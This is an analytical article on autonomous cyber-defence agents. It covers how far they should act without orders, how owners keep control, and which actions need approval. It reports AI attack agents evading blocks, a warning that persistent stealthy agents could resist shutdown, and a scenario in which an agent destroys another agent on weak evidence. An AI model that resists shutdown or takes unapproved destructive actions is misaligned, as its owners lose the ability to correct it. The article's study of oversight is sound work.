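# Autonomy and Obedience to Command in Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents

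## What a cyber-defence agent is and what it means to command one

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that observes the computers or networks it protects, chooses defensive actions and carries them out without waiting for a person to approve each one. An owner might put one on a company's servers, in the control system of a power station or aboard a military drone. The case for such software is that an attack can finish before a human responder has read the alert, and the connection to that responder may be down. The owner is still responsible for what the agent does, and will eventually want to redirect it, correct a mistake, update it or switch it off. How much the agent may do alone and how well it obeys orders are separate design questions, though the answer to one limits the answers to the other.

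### What the agent senses and does

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018, revised 2019) set out a design for such agents on behalf of a NATO research group. They call any piece of information that reaches the agent a "percept". A percept can be a change to a file, the result of a network probe, or a signal that somebody has accessed a fake web page that no legitimate user has reason to visit.

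The mildest actions only gather more information. The agent can check whether system files are intact, or run a suspicious program in a sandbox, a sealed-off space where it can do no harm. The agent can also deceive the intruder, for instance by planting a fake password file that raises an alarm when someone opens it. Stronger actions change the system. The agent can quarantine a file to stop it from running, delete the file, or isolate a whole machine by cutting its connections. Afterwards it can restore the system by reinstalling software and restarting services.

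These stronger actions can harm the owner. The owner can restore a quarantined file but may not be able to recover a deleted one, and an isolated machine stops doing the work people need from it. The danger is greatest when the agent mistakes a harmless program or message for an attack, which is called a false positive. Kott and colleagues accept that an agent may break a friendly computer or destroy important data. They argue that in a military setting, the owner has to weigh that risk against the death or destruction that could follow if the agent does nothing.

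They also describe an invented attack on a parked military vehicle. Maintenance equipment carries malware onto the computer that controls the vehicle's movement, where an agent is already logging file transfers and configuration changes. When the malware starts scanning for the battle management system, which handles the crew's tasking and status reports, the agent detects this, warns the agents on the other subsystems and raises an alert that starts diagnostics. A notice goes to headquarters. The malware still breaks into the battle management system and alters a configuration file, and a second agent detects that the change was unauthorised or made outside a maintenance period. The agent in the radio system, already warned, instructs that system to reject configuration changes made without special privileges, and the malware fails to hijack a radio channel. The agents then isolate their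 subsystems and begin recovery, and the maintenance team finds the malware.

For most of this episode the agents watch, warn and call for diagnostics, and they block something only at the third subsystem. The case is also easy because the link to headquarters is working and mechanics are close at hand. Kott and colleagues point out that on a mission the agents might have to restore the vehicle with very little human help.

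### How it differs from antivirus software and scripts

Antivirus software also detects and quarantines. It blocks files and behaviour that match known signs of malware, and people deal with the rest of the attack. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls his agent "a doer, not merely a watcher", but he concedes that today's tools also stop suspicious connections and remove suspected malware. He finds that they lack planning. When a capable attacker is still inside the system, existing tools do little to weigh several responses, carry out one that takes many steps and then repair the damage, which is work that incident responders and system administrators do.

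A scripted response is a rule that an engineer wrote in advance, such as "if a machine contacts a known malicious address, disconnect it". That script would disconnect a hospital's only pharmacy server just as it would a spare laptop. An agent instead builds a plan, which Kott and colleagues define as a sequence or branching graph of actions meant to improve the system's state, and checks whether the steps are working as it carries them out.

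The boundary between an agent and simpler automation is blurred in practice. Kott expects the agent to use simple condition-action rules when it has no time to deliberate. In one arrangement that Kott and colleagues describe, a master agent makes the decisions, and its clients on other machines may be just scripts that send data and execute commands.

### The vocabulary of command

| Term | Meaning |
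|---|---|
| Autonomy | The range of decisions an agent may and can take without an outside order |
| Responsiveness to command | How reliably and how quickly an authentic outside order changes what the agent does |
| Controllability | The owner's ability to observe, redirect, correct, update and stop the agent |
| Usability | How far the owner can put the agent to the tasks wanted, and learn from it what it has done |
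| Stealth | The agent's ability to keep an attacker from noticing its presence and activity |
| Resilience | The ability to go on defending after the loss of links, peers or parts of the agent |
| Command node | The person or system entitled to give the agent orders; military texts write "C2", for command and control |
| Command channel | The link that carries orders to the agent and reports back from it |
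| Fallback rule | What the agent does when it has asked for an order and no answer has come |
| Standing limit | A restriction that the owner fixes before deployment and that holds without any further message |

A cyber-defence agent's autonomy depends on the action. The same agent may delete known malware on its own but need an order to disconnect a mail server, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous the agent is as a whole.

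Responsiveness is only one part of controllability. An agent that stops as soon as it is ordered to but keeps no record of its earlier actions is responsive but still hard to correct. CIR Magazine reported in *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations deploying AI agents to combine an emergency shutdown with logging, auditing and human oversight, and to assess how much autonomy the system needs. Usability is a further matter, since an owner may be able to stop an agent at any moment but have no way to tell it to guard the payroll database first this week.

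An agent can be autonomous and obedient at once. Suppose an agent on a company's file server is allowed to quarantine any file and end any process overnight without asking. When an analyst logs in the next morning and tells it to release a file and leave one folder alone, it complies within a second and reports what it did during the night. An agent can also decide almost nothing and yet be out of reach of commands. A small monitoring script on an ocean buoy can only write to a log and close one network port, but it may be out of radio contact for weeks.

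An engineer can give an agent wide discretion without putting it beyond the owner's orders, but stealth and resilience make the agent harder to command. A stealthy agent hides only from the attacker, but the attacker may notice its messages to the owner. For resilience, Kott and colleagues compare the master-and-clients arrangement with a network of equal agents. The network has no single point of failure, and agents that lose contact can go on protecting their part of the system, but communication and coordination are more complicated. There is also no single place to send an order, so an owner who wants to stop every agent must reach each one or trust them to pass the message on.

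### In, on and out of the loop

A human can be in, on or out of the loop when the agent acts. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes disconnecting an infected laptop from the network and does so only if an analyst approves. With a human on the loop, the agent disconnects the laptop at once, while an analyst watches and can reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, the agent disconnects the laptop without anyone taking part, though an analyst may read about it the next day. One agent can work in all three ways, depending on the action.

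On-the-loop supervision needs a working link and an attentive person. If the link drops or nobody is watching, the human is out of the loop, even though nobody has changed a setting. Kott and colleagues expect their agents to move between these conditions, acting autonomously where necessary and working under human control "when ordered to do so and when conditions permit such a control".

### NATO's design

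NATO's research group IST-152, "Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense and Resilience", worked from September 2016 to October 2019. Contributors to its report included people from the US Army's research laboratory, the French company Thales, NATO's cyber-defence centre in Tallinn and several European universities. The group produced a reference architecture, a common plan of an agent's parts and how they connect, so that agents from different nations would be more likely to work together. It named the agent AICA, for Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent. To the group's knowledge, nobody had yet built one with all the capabilities it wanted.

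The group narrowed the problem to a single vehicle, ship or drone with malware already on board, or suspected to be. Jamming or radio silence may cut it off from help, and any crew will lack the skill or the time to fight the malware themselves, which is why the agent must be able to act alone. It has five main functions:

- Sensing and world state identification collects data from the system and from the agent itself, and compares them with learned patterns to spot a problem.
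- Planning and action selection draws up possible responses from a repertoire of actions, then picks and adjusts one in the light of the agent's goals and the practical constraints.
- Collaboration and negotiation exchanges information with other agents, a command node or a human operator, and works out a joint conclusion with them.
- Action execution carries out the plan in order, monitors whether each step succeeded and had the intended effect, and adjusts the plan if it did not.
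- Learning uses feedback from the agent's actions and surroundings to improve the other functions.

The command node appears in this overview mainly as a partner in the third function, alongside other agents. That is an odd role for a commander, whom one obeys rather than negotiates with as a peer. Kott and colleagues allow that the agent might delegate the coordination of a wider response to the command node, but they say this has not yet been studied, and they leave the exchange protocol and the negotiation process to later research.

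### Two requirements that pull apart

Kott and colleagues require AICA to reside on its platform "in a persistent and stealthy manner", work when communications are limited or absent, and make its own decisions without depending on an external controller. They also require provisions for a human controller to "observe, direct, and modify the actions of the agent", with the condition "when a need arises and circumstances permit".

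The condition prevents an outright contradiction, but it makes the owner's control depend on circumstances that an enemy can change, for example by jamming the radio. The requirement also does not specify who judges that a need has arisen. The owner may be unable to see the machine, while the agent can see it but may itself be what has gone wrong.

Kott warns that messages between friendly agents can reveal AICA to the malware. A report to the owner can do the same. He also expects sophisticated malware to spoof a system's communications, so an order may come from the attacker. If the agent obeys every message, the attacker can switch it off, but if it distrusts anything unusual, it may ignore its owner in an emergency. The NATO requirement has the agent send data relevant to its own trustworthiness "whenever requested", with no exception for stealth. Kott's 2023 account adds a condition,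 so that the agent reports "whenever requested and when conditions permit".

Designers therefore have to give an agent enough independence to defend a system when nobody can reach it, while letting its owner observe, redirect, correct, update and stop it whenever there is a link. The owner also has to decide in advance what will govern the agent when there is no link. Kott outlines a division of labour between the agent, which is on the spot but may meet malware it cannot beat, and a remote centre, which is more skilled but may be cut off. He asks for a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth between them.

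### Who is building such agents in 2026

Governments now plan to use agents well beyond military vehicles. On 27 May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint for a national capability that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence". "Agentic AI" here means AI systems that plan and take actions, today usually built around a large language model. ThePrint published the full text of her lecture as *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). Computer Weekly gave a five-year target in *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, but Keast-Butler named no date in the lecture, and the NCSC, part of GCHQ, gave no timeline when it published further plans in July under the name Cyber Shield.

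The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes "red" agents that probe systems for weaknesses, paired with "blue" agents that defend them. Both would work under the control of the organisations that own the systems. The plan also includes fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, which did not yet exist in July. Under the specification, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), owners, government bodies or regulators would set the limits within which the agents work, and the agents should be able to run national operations on behalf of the UK or act under the authority of a single organisation. An agent in a water company's network could then have two commanders, and someone will have to decide whose order prevails.

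Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly worried about more ordinary problems, such as old equipment, slow patching and weak passwords. Dave Chismon opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender usually needs somebody's consent to change a live system.

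The White House released President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America on 6 March 2026. *White House Unveils President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) presents the strategy as covering both offensive and defensive missions. The strategy's passage on AI, quoted in Cyber Daily, promises tools to "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors" and the rapid adoption of agentic AI for network defence and "disruption". The White House budget office is working with federal agencies to adopt AI-powered defences for their networks, according to the *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence*.

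Disruption involves acting on other people's systems, where losing control of an agent could do wider harm. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026), researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warn that agents built to defeat an adversary's defences and keep operating under attack are also the most likely to be able to resist shutdown. The researchers are mainly concerned with offensive campaigns, but NATO's designers also asked for persistence, concealment and self-defence in an agent meant only to protect its own side's machines.

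## Deciding whether the agent must act without orders

Persistence, concealment and self-defence make an agent harder to control, so an owner needs a good reason to want them. Designers usually give three. An attack may move faster than people can respond. The link to the command node may be down because an enemy has jammed or cut it, or because the owner has ordered radio silence. The agent's messages may also reveal it to malware that will try to destroy it. Each reason has its own premises and justifies a different amount of independence, though designers often combine them into one case for autonomy.

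### When an attack moves faster than people

The argument from speed has four premises. The attack does serious harm within some period. A person needs longer than that to read the alert, understand it and reply. The agent can recognise the attack and respond in time. The harm from waiting is worse than the harm the agent's own mistakes would do. If all four hold, the agent should act without asking for approval. It still has no reason to ignore a later order or to keep quiet about what it has done.

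Military researchers made this argument well before the current wave of AI agents. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a 2017 NATO workshop, calls for agents that react "far faster than human reaction time". *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) adds that the scale and complexity of future military networks would overwhelm the people monitoring them.

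Most figures on attack speed come from security vendors, which sell defences against these attacks. A common measure is "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine accessed to another. CrowdStrike (2026), a vendor, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the average was 65% faster than the year before and that in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of first access.

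Vendors' figures for AI-driven attacks in 2026 vary widely. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike case in which an AI agent was operating inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. Access controls or firewalls blocked its first attempt. Within 29 seconds it had switched tactics and targeted the domain controller, the server that manages logins for the whole network. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five credential hashes, or scrambled versions of passwords.

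Adam Meyers of the security vendor CrowdStrike describes complete intrusions in minutes and 26 AI-driven adversaries tracked in 30 days, in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026). Microsoft, which also sells security products, says attackers need minutes after the initial break-in, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a slower case from Unit 42, the research arm of the vendor Palo Alto Networks, in which AI agents helped an attacker do in under ten hours what had previously taken weeks.

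These numbers measure different things. An analyst who answers alerts within ten minutes could have stepped in before the Argentine attacker took the hashes, though not before it changed tactics. A ten-hour intrusion leaves a night shift plenty of time if somebody notices it. Breakout is only a step towards damage, and CrowdStrike is moving away from it as a measure. The sample also includes only attackers who left their tools in open directories, where CrowdStrike could watch the AI agents at work. More careful attackers may be faster or slower.

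The NCSC, which has no product to sell, agrees that attacks are getting faster. In November 2026, its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* advised organisations on attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". Faster attacks do not necessarily mean more attacks, however. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

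The second premise concerns the defender's own staff, so it can't be established from these figures. The owner has to time how long its analysts take to answer at three in the morning. The owner should also distinguish breakout time from the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use by attackers. That interval is shrinking too, which is a reason to patch sooner, but a person can approve a patch before any attack begins.

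### When nobody can reach the agent

The usual alternative to an independent agent is central defence. Sensors send data to one place, where analysts and powerful tools find the malware and direct the response remotely. Kott and colleagues designed AICA for vehicles that can lose contact with such a centre because of jamming or radio silence.

An agent needs to act without orders only if its link is down during an attack, nobody on the spot can do the work, and the attack would do serious harm before contact returns. A bad link alone does not establish that need. The agent must also be able to operate with what it has on board. If it depends on a model on a remote server, it can neither make decisions nor receive orders when the link fails.

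If these premises hold, the agent needs authority to act while it is cut off, but the premises don't justify extending that authority to times when the link is working. The owner could require approval for the same action once the vehicle is back in contact.

Even without jamming, an agent that isolates an infected machine may cut its own connection to the owner. In an office, somebody can walk over to the machine, or the engineer can leave one management connection open. Both remedies may be unavailable on an uncrewed aircraft.

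### When a message gives the agent away

The argument from stealth assumes that malware will look for the agent and can disable it once found. Théron and Kott expect AICA to be "the first target of enemy malware". Silence helps only if the agent's messages expose it more than its defensive actions already do, and if the designer has no good way to hide those messages or send them by a separate route.

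An appendix to the NATO reference architecture suggests a way to weaken the argument: place the agent on the same physical device as the operating system it protects, but outside that system, so that malware inside it should be unable to see the agent. If the separation works, the agent can stay hidden without being completely silent. But its messages still cross a network that malware may be watching, and how much risk each one adds depends on the design of the command channel.

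Radio silence and stealth against malware also involve different observers. Radio silence hides a vehicle from an outside enemy listening for transmissions. The vehicle can still receive, so the owner can broadcast an order but will get no acknowledgement. The stealth AICA needs hides software from malware on the same platform. If the malware can read internal traffic, an incoming order may be as revealing as an outgoing report.

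This is the only one of the three arguments that supports cutting contact with the owner even when the link works. It does not imply that the agent should have wide powers, since a concealed agent might only watch and keep records for a technician to collect later.

### A vehicle, a company and a plant

| Premise | Jammed military vehicle | Company network | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would answer too late | Yes, while the jamming lasts | For the fastest attacks, and more often at night | For some attacks, although operators are on site |
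| The link is down during the attack | Often | Seldom, unless the attacker or the agent cuts it | Seldom inside the plant; outside links may be closed by design |
| Nobody on the spot can respond | Usually | Seldom during working hours | Operators know the machinery but perhaps not the malware |
| Silence protects the agent | Plausibly | Rarely, since intruders expect security software | Uncertain |
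| Waiting does more harm than a mistaken action | Often | Depends on the system | Hard to say, since both can cause physical damage |

The vehicle, the setting for which the NATO group designed AICA, is the best case for letting the agent act without orders. The case is strongest while the vehicle's communications are jammed and weaker once it returns to base.

On a company network, speed is usually the only argument for letting the agent act without orders, and it applies only to certain actions. The agent cannot wait for approval to end a process that has begun to encrypt files, but disconnecting the finance department can often wait because an analyst is on shift or reachable by phone. Hiding the agent's existence gains little, since an intruder will assume that a company has some kind of security software.

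The plant is the hardest setting to judge. According to BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, many operators of critical infrastructure use industrial control systems that were not originally designed with security in mind. The UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026. These are good reasons to protect a plant better, but they don't show that its operators would respond too slowly. Old and fragile equipment also makes the agent's own actions harder to predict, since isolating a controller to stop an intruder might also stop a pump.

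Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar, who wrote the chapter on operating environments in the NATO workshop report, write that critical systems mostly rely on a clear division of responsibilities, rigorously trained staff, and procedures that limit the effects of human error. They expect autonomous agents to introduce "whole new classes of errors" for which such procedures do not yet exist.

### What the owner gives up

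Letting the agent decide and making it hard to reach have separate drawbacks for the owner. A jammed link has much the same effects as deliberate concealment, but those effects end when contact returns.

To assign new tasks, an owner can change an autonomous agent's priorities whenever the link works, although giving it new abilities may be harder. Many experimental defence agents learn by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning) and choose from a fixed set of actions. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that adding an action means changing the agent's architecture and retraining it. An agent that is out of reach cannot receive new priorities, so if commanders give the vehicle a different mission, the agent goes on protecting the systems that mattered for the old one.

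Mistakes are harder to stop when an agent acts without orders or limits contact to stay hidden. An autonomous agent acts before anyone has reviewed its decision, and Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* that the NCSC has warned that an agent's speed makes problems harder to spot. Concealment also delays the remedy, because the emergency shutdown that the NCSC recommends is of little use if the agent rarely opens the channel for receiving it. Suppose an agent mistakes a routine software update for malware and removes it from one machine after another. If the owner can reach the agent, the damage ends soon after an analyst notices. Otherwise, it continues until the next contact, perhaps at the end of a patrol.

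AICA makes most of its own decisions, but Kott and colleagues still provide for a remote controller to update its software. An agent that is out of reach misses those updates while the malware keeps changing. The NATO design compensates by having the agent learn on its own, but the longer it learns in isolation, the less it may resemble the version its owner tested.

Coordination can fail even when every agent is reachable. One agent may isolate a server just as another is moving services onto it. With a working channel, a command node can settle the conflict. But Kott and colleagues accept that AICA will often have to forgo collaboration because the enemy is blocking or watching its communications. In their example of the parked vehicle, the agent in the radio system was ready for the malware because other agents had warned it. Without collaboration, it would not have received that warning.

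Autonomy need not reduce an agent's reporting to human operators, which Théron and Kott include among AICA's five functions. A concealed or disconnected agent, however, has to delay or shorten its reports. In a battlefield scenario from the NATO report, agents keep compressed records and upload them once they reach a less contested area. By then a wrong decision may have been affecting the mission for hours.

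Operators need to know why the agent acted to judge whether to step in, but the reason can be difficult to find even with a full report. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning stores an agent's policy in the weights of a neural network, which people find hard to interpret. An agent that follows written rules can at least report the rule it applied. The difficulty comes from how the agent makes decisions, so it also affects agents in constant contact. When an agent is out of reach, the investigation is also delayed, and new entries may overwrite the logs it needs.

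Much of the literature groups these drawbacks together. Kott and colleagues give separate reasons for the two properties: the agent must be autonomous because human experts are scarce on the battlefield, and stealthy because malware will hunt it. But they weigh the drawbacks of an autonomous agent as a whole. A civilian owner can often avoid the drawbacks of stealth. For example, a company that wants an agent to stop ransomware overnight needs it to decide quickly, but doesn't need to make it hard to reach.

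### Whether the agent repays its cost

Thomas and Drašar doubt that an agent is always worth having where links are unreliable. An agent may depend on its link for orders, coordination with other agents or computing power, and losing the link would then severely impair it. If it needs a stable link to decide quickly, or if its decisions must be accurate under all conditions, they consider it "up to debate" whether the agent justifies the extra training, changed procedures and certification.

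Their doubt mainly concerns agents that need the link. An agent with everything on board avoids part of it, but Thomas and Drašar identify another difficulty. Agents in buildings can expect enough power, processing capacity and connectivity for the most complicated tasks, while those on vehicles or carried by soldiers have less of each. The platforms that most need an independent agent are therefore the least able to run a good one. Hardware has improved since 2017, but a small drone still has less room for it than a data centre. The NATO group reprinted the chapter as an appendix to its reference architecture, so the doubt and the case for AICA appear in the same volume.

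The NATO group answers this question by comparing harms. It weighs the damage from a single action against the harm of doing nothing, and the drawbacks of the agent as a whole against what the enemy may do if there is no agent. Théron and Kott repeat the second comparison. That comparison alone does not show that the agent must act without orders, because an owner has options other than an independent agent or none at all. The agent could act only on approval, or it could collect evidence until the vehicle returns to base.

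The version about a single action is more useful, but it also leaves out an option. If a person is within reach, the alternative to acting is to ask and wait. The enemy harm that counts is then only the additional harm done during the wait. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is genuine, *W* the extra harm that a real attack would do while a person decides, and *M* the harm from a mistaken action. If the person would always decide correctly, the agent should act at once when

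*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *M*

Imagine that an agent is 95% sure that an intruder controls a hospital's pharmacy server. Wrongly isolating the server would cost the equivalent of £500,000, so the expected cost of a mistake is 5% of that, or £25,000. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to answer and a real attack would do £100,000 of further damage in that time, the expected cost of waiting is £95,000, and the agent should act. If the analyst answers within a minute and the extra damage would be £5,000, waiting costs only £4,750, and the agent should ask. The attack and the agent are the same in both cases. (People also make mistakes, of course, and the more often they do, the weaker the case for asking.)

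When a vehicle's communications are jammed, the wait may last for the rest of the mission. *W* is then close to all the harm the enemy can do, so the NATO comparison seems natural. In a company with analysts on call, *W* is usually much smaller, so the comparison does not automatically apply.

Civilian systems also differ in who can accept the risks. A military commander has authority to accept them for the people on the vehicle, but a hospital's patients have not agreed to let software take risks with the pharmacy, and a company may owe its customers compensation for an outage that its own agent caused. Kott and colleagues do not claim that the two settings are alike. They discuss an old controversy over "good viruses", programs that spread by themselves for a useful purpose, and reply that the objections do not apply to AICA, partly because it operates only in military environments.

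The comparison does carry over to some emergencies. An attack on a water works or a hospital can threaten lives, and leaving the attack unchecked for an hour may be worse than a mistaken shutdown. But a mistaken shutdown there can also threaten lives, so higher stakes do not automatically favour letting the agent act without orders. The owner needs to know how often the agent is wrong and what its errors would do to that site.

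### Why defenders cannot simply copy attackers

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot let AI agents run freely, even if attackers do. His reasoning, as Martin sets it out, is that an attacker gets a clear signal of success, such as when an exploit works or malware "calls home", and automated tools do well with such signals. A defender often has no comparable sign that an action has worked.

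The defender also acts on the live systems it protects. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a bad patch can take down the remote-access service, and a bad firewall rule can break part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

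His reasoning is persuasive for actions with wide effects. It is less persuasive for narrow ones, where the agent can measure success by checking whether a process has ended and whether the service it belonged to is still responding. Requiring a person to weigh every action would also be too slow for the attack that spreads in 27 seconds. Chismon leaves some room for automation, since the criteria in the NCSC's framework are its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts.

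He does not think agentic defence is ready to be relied on, and says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. His agency is nevertheless building Cyber Shield. This is consistent with his view if the programme becomes more autonomous as the research succeeds, but the programme is not evidence that agentic defence already works.

Dotterrer and colleagues, at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They use the term "control deficit" for the widening gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and the means people have to use them responsibly. They begin with an attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which its Claude model compromised several networks with limited human intervention. One person can automate an attack in this way with little infrastructure, whereas a defender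 has to integrate an agent with existing systems, validate it and coordinate its use across an organisation.

The deficit has four parts, which reinforce one another. Agents have technical weaknesses, including a gap between the simulations they train in and the networks they must defend. Operators therefore do not trust them, and organisations delay using them. Without experience of real use, officials cannot write sound rules. Meanwhile, attackers adopt the same technology, which leaves defenders less time to fix the weaknesses.

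This is a structured expert judgement, based on three months of weekly discussions in which the West Point team drew on published research and its own experience. The team did not measure the size of the gap or show that it is growing. The weakest step in the argument is from distrust to delay, because an owner can use an agent that it does not fully trust. The owner can start with approved or easily reversible actions, over a working link, and record how often the agent was right. Both the operators and the rule-makers lack that record, and an agent that starts out concealed and independent would produce much less of it.

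Dotterrer and colleagues also insist less than Chismon on having a person approve each action. They cite research suggesting that agents can sometimes follow the spirit of the law of war without a human in the loop and may avoid errors that people make under stress. An owner should therefore compare the agent with the people who would actually be on duty, taking into account how tired they are likely to be.

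### Reaching a decision

The owner should answer the following questions separately for each action in each setting, because the answers for deleting a file may not apply to disconnecting a server.

1. **With the link working, would asking first do more expected harm than acting on the agent's own judgement?** Count the damage done during the wait and any danger that the request itself would reveal the agent. If the answer is yes, give the agent *permanent independence* for this action. If no, go on.
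2. **Is the link likely to be down during an attack, with nobody on the spot who can respond?** If no, the agent needs *no independence*. If yes, go on.
3. **Would leaving the attack alone until contact returns do more expected harm than letting the agent act?** If yes, give it *independence only when the link fails*. If no, it needs *no independence*, and should record what it sees until someone can respond.

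On a company network, an agent should usually have permanent permission to act without orders when it ends a process that is rapidly encrypting files, but not when it disconnects the mail server while analysts are on call. On a vehicle whose communications are jammed, the need to restore a navigation computer from a clean copy may justify letting the agent act without orders until contact returns. In a plant with operators in the control room, an agent should normally ask them before isolating a controller.

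Permanent independence means only that the agent may always decide to act without orders. The owner should still keep a channel open for reports and for an order to stop, unless contact itself would endanger the agent. If the agent becomes independent only when the link fails, an attacker who can jam the link can choose when that happens. The owner should therefore grant such an agent only the powers it would be willing to let the agent use at a time chosen by an attacker.

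## Choosing which actions need approval

An owner who lets an agent act alone still has to write down what it may do. The rule "may isolate infected machines" is too loose because it covers both laptops and essential servers. A usable rule names the action, the machines it may affect and how sure the agent must be.

Whether an action should need approval depends mainly on whether the owner can undo it, how many machines and people it affects, how much harm it would do if it were a mistake, and how much harm could result from waiting for an answer.

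### Defaults for common actions

The defaults below are a starting point for a company network with analysts on call. "Automatic" means the agent acts at once and reports what it did. "Ask" means it waits for a person to approve.

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Reach | Cost if mistaken | Cost of delay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log activity | Nothing to undo | One machine | Storage, some staff privacy | Evidence may be lost for good | Automatic |
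| Alert an analyst | No, but the system is unchanged | The analyst | A few minutes' attention | Nobody else can respond | Automatic |
| Deceive, e.g. plant a fake password file | Yes | One machine or part of the network | Low, unless staff start using the decoy | The intruder moves on unobserved | Automatic, from an approved list of decoys |
| Block a connection | Yes, within seconds | Both ends of the connection | A service may stop | High if data is leaving | Automatic for a limited time; ask for essential services |
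| Quarantine a file | Usually | One machine, or all of them if agents share the rule | A program stops working | High if the file is about to run | Automatic on one machine; ask for system files or company-wide action |
| Isolate a machine | Yes, if a management connection survives | Everyone who uses the machine | Small for a laptop, severe for a server | High while an intruder is spreading | Automatic for laptops; ask for servers and controllers |
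| Delete a file | Only from a backup | One machine and whatever depends on the file | Possibly permanent loss | Low once the file is in quarantine | Ask |
| Overwrite another agent | Only from a saved copy | Another machine | Loss of a working defender and its records | Low once that machine is isolated | Ask |

Deleting a file and overwriting an agent are the hardest actions to undo, but they are rarely urgent, because a milder action can stop the immediate harm. An analyst can decide the next morning whether to delete a file that the agent has already quarantined.

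An action's reach also grows when the agent repeats it. Isolating one laptop is a minor nuisance, but isolating two hundred shuts down the office, even if the agent had permission for each one. The owner can require the agent to ask for approval before isolating more than, say, five laptops in an hour. An attacker might use up that allowance by infecting five unimportant machines first, so the request to isolate a sixth should go to the duty analyst as an emergency.

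The harm a mistake does also depends on what the machine is doing at the time. Kott and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in combat with an altered system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission. The agent can do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the entire computer system. Shutting down a radio matters little on a parked vehicle, but in combat it could cut the crew off from help. In an urgent situation, AICA is meant to choose one of the first plans it generates instead of waiting for better ones. It therefore spends the least time planning when a mistake may do the most harm, which is a good reason to settle its permissions beforehand.

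### What NATO's design permits

AICA must be able to delete or quarantine software on its own, but Kott and colleagues put two limits on these "destructive actions". The agent must follow rules of engagement, which are military orders on when and how a force may act against an enemy, and it may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. Kott and colleagues do not write out any rules of engagement, so whoever deploys the agent must decide most of what it has the authority to do.

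Restricting an agent's destructive actions to its own computer limits their reach, but not necessarily their harm. Quarantining one file on the computer that manages a battle could be worse than wiping a spare tablet. The rule is also hard to apply when an agent's parts run on several devices, as the NATO design allows.

In an appendix to the same report, an imaginary agent called Blue-17 breaks the rule during a 28-second scenario. Blue-17 suspects that there is malware on its device but is not confident in the detection, so it first confines the malware to a honeypot, a decoy system in which it can watch the attacker. It then receives a message with an invalid signature from Blue-23, an agent on a different device. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 is compromised, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of Blue-17.

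The first response is sensible because confinement gains time and does little harm. The second rests on weak evidence, since an invalid signature may mean either that Blue-23 is compromised or that malware forged a message in its name. If the message was forged, Blue-17 has destroyed an uncompromised ally. An attacker who knew the rule could use forged messages to make the agents destroy one another. The software on Blue-23's device authenticates the overwrite, but this only confirms who is making the change, not whether it is justified.

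The appendix also discusses a semi-autonomous agent that would defer to a human analyst when its confidence in a detection is low to moderate, as an example and not a requirement for every AICA. This rule is reasonable if the agent's confidence is accurate, but an overconfident agent will defer too rarely, even though it most needs checking. The owner should compare the agent's confidence scores with how often its detections were correct. If only half the alarms it scored at 95% turned out to be real, the threshold for acting alone needs to change.

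### Why most alarms can be false

Most of the alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false. Suppose an agent examines one million events, of which 100 are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% are real. If the agent acted on every alarm, it would act against roughly ten harmless events for every hostile one.

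The problem comes from the base rate, the share of events that are hostile to begin with. Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems. The same detector gives very different results as conditions change:

| Situation | Hostile events per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
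|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Large attack | 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| Ordinary day, with a second, independent check of equal accuracy | 100 | 98 | 1 | 99% |

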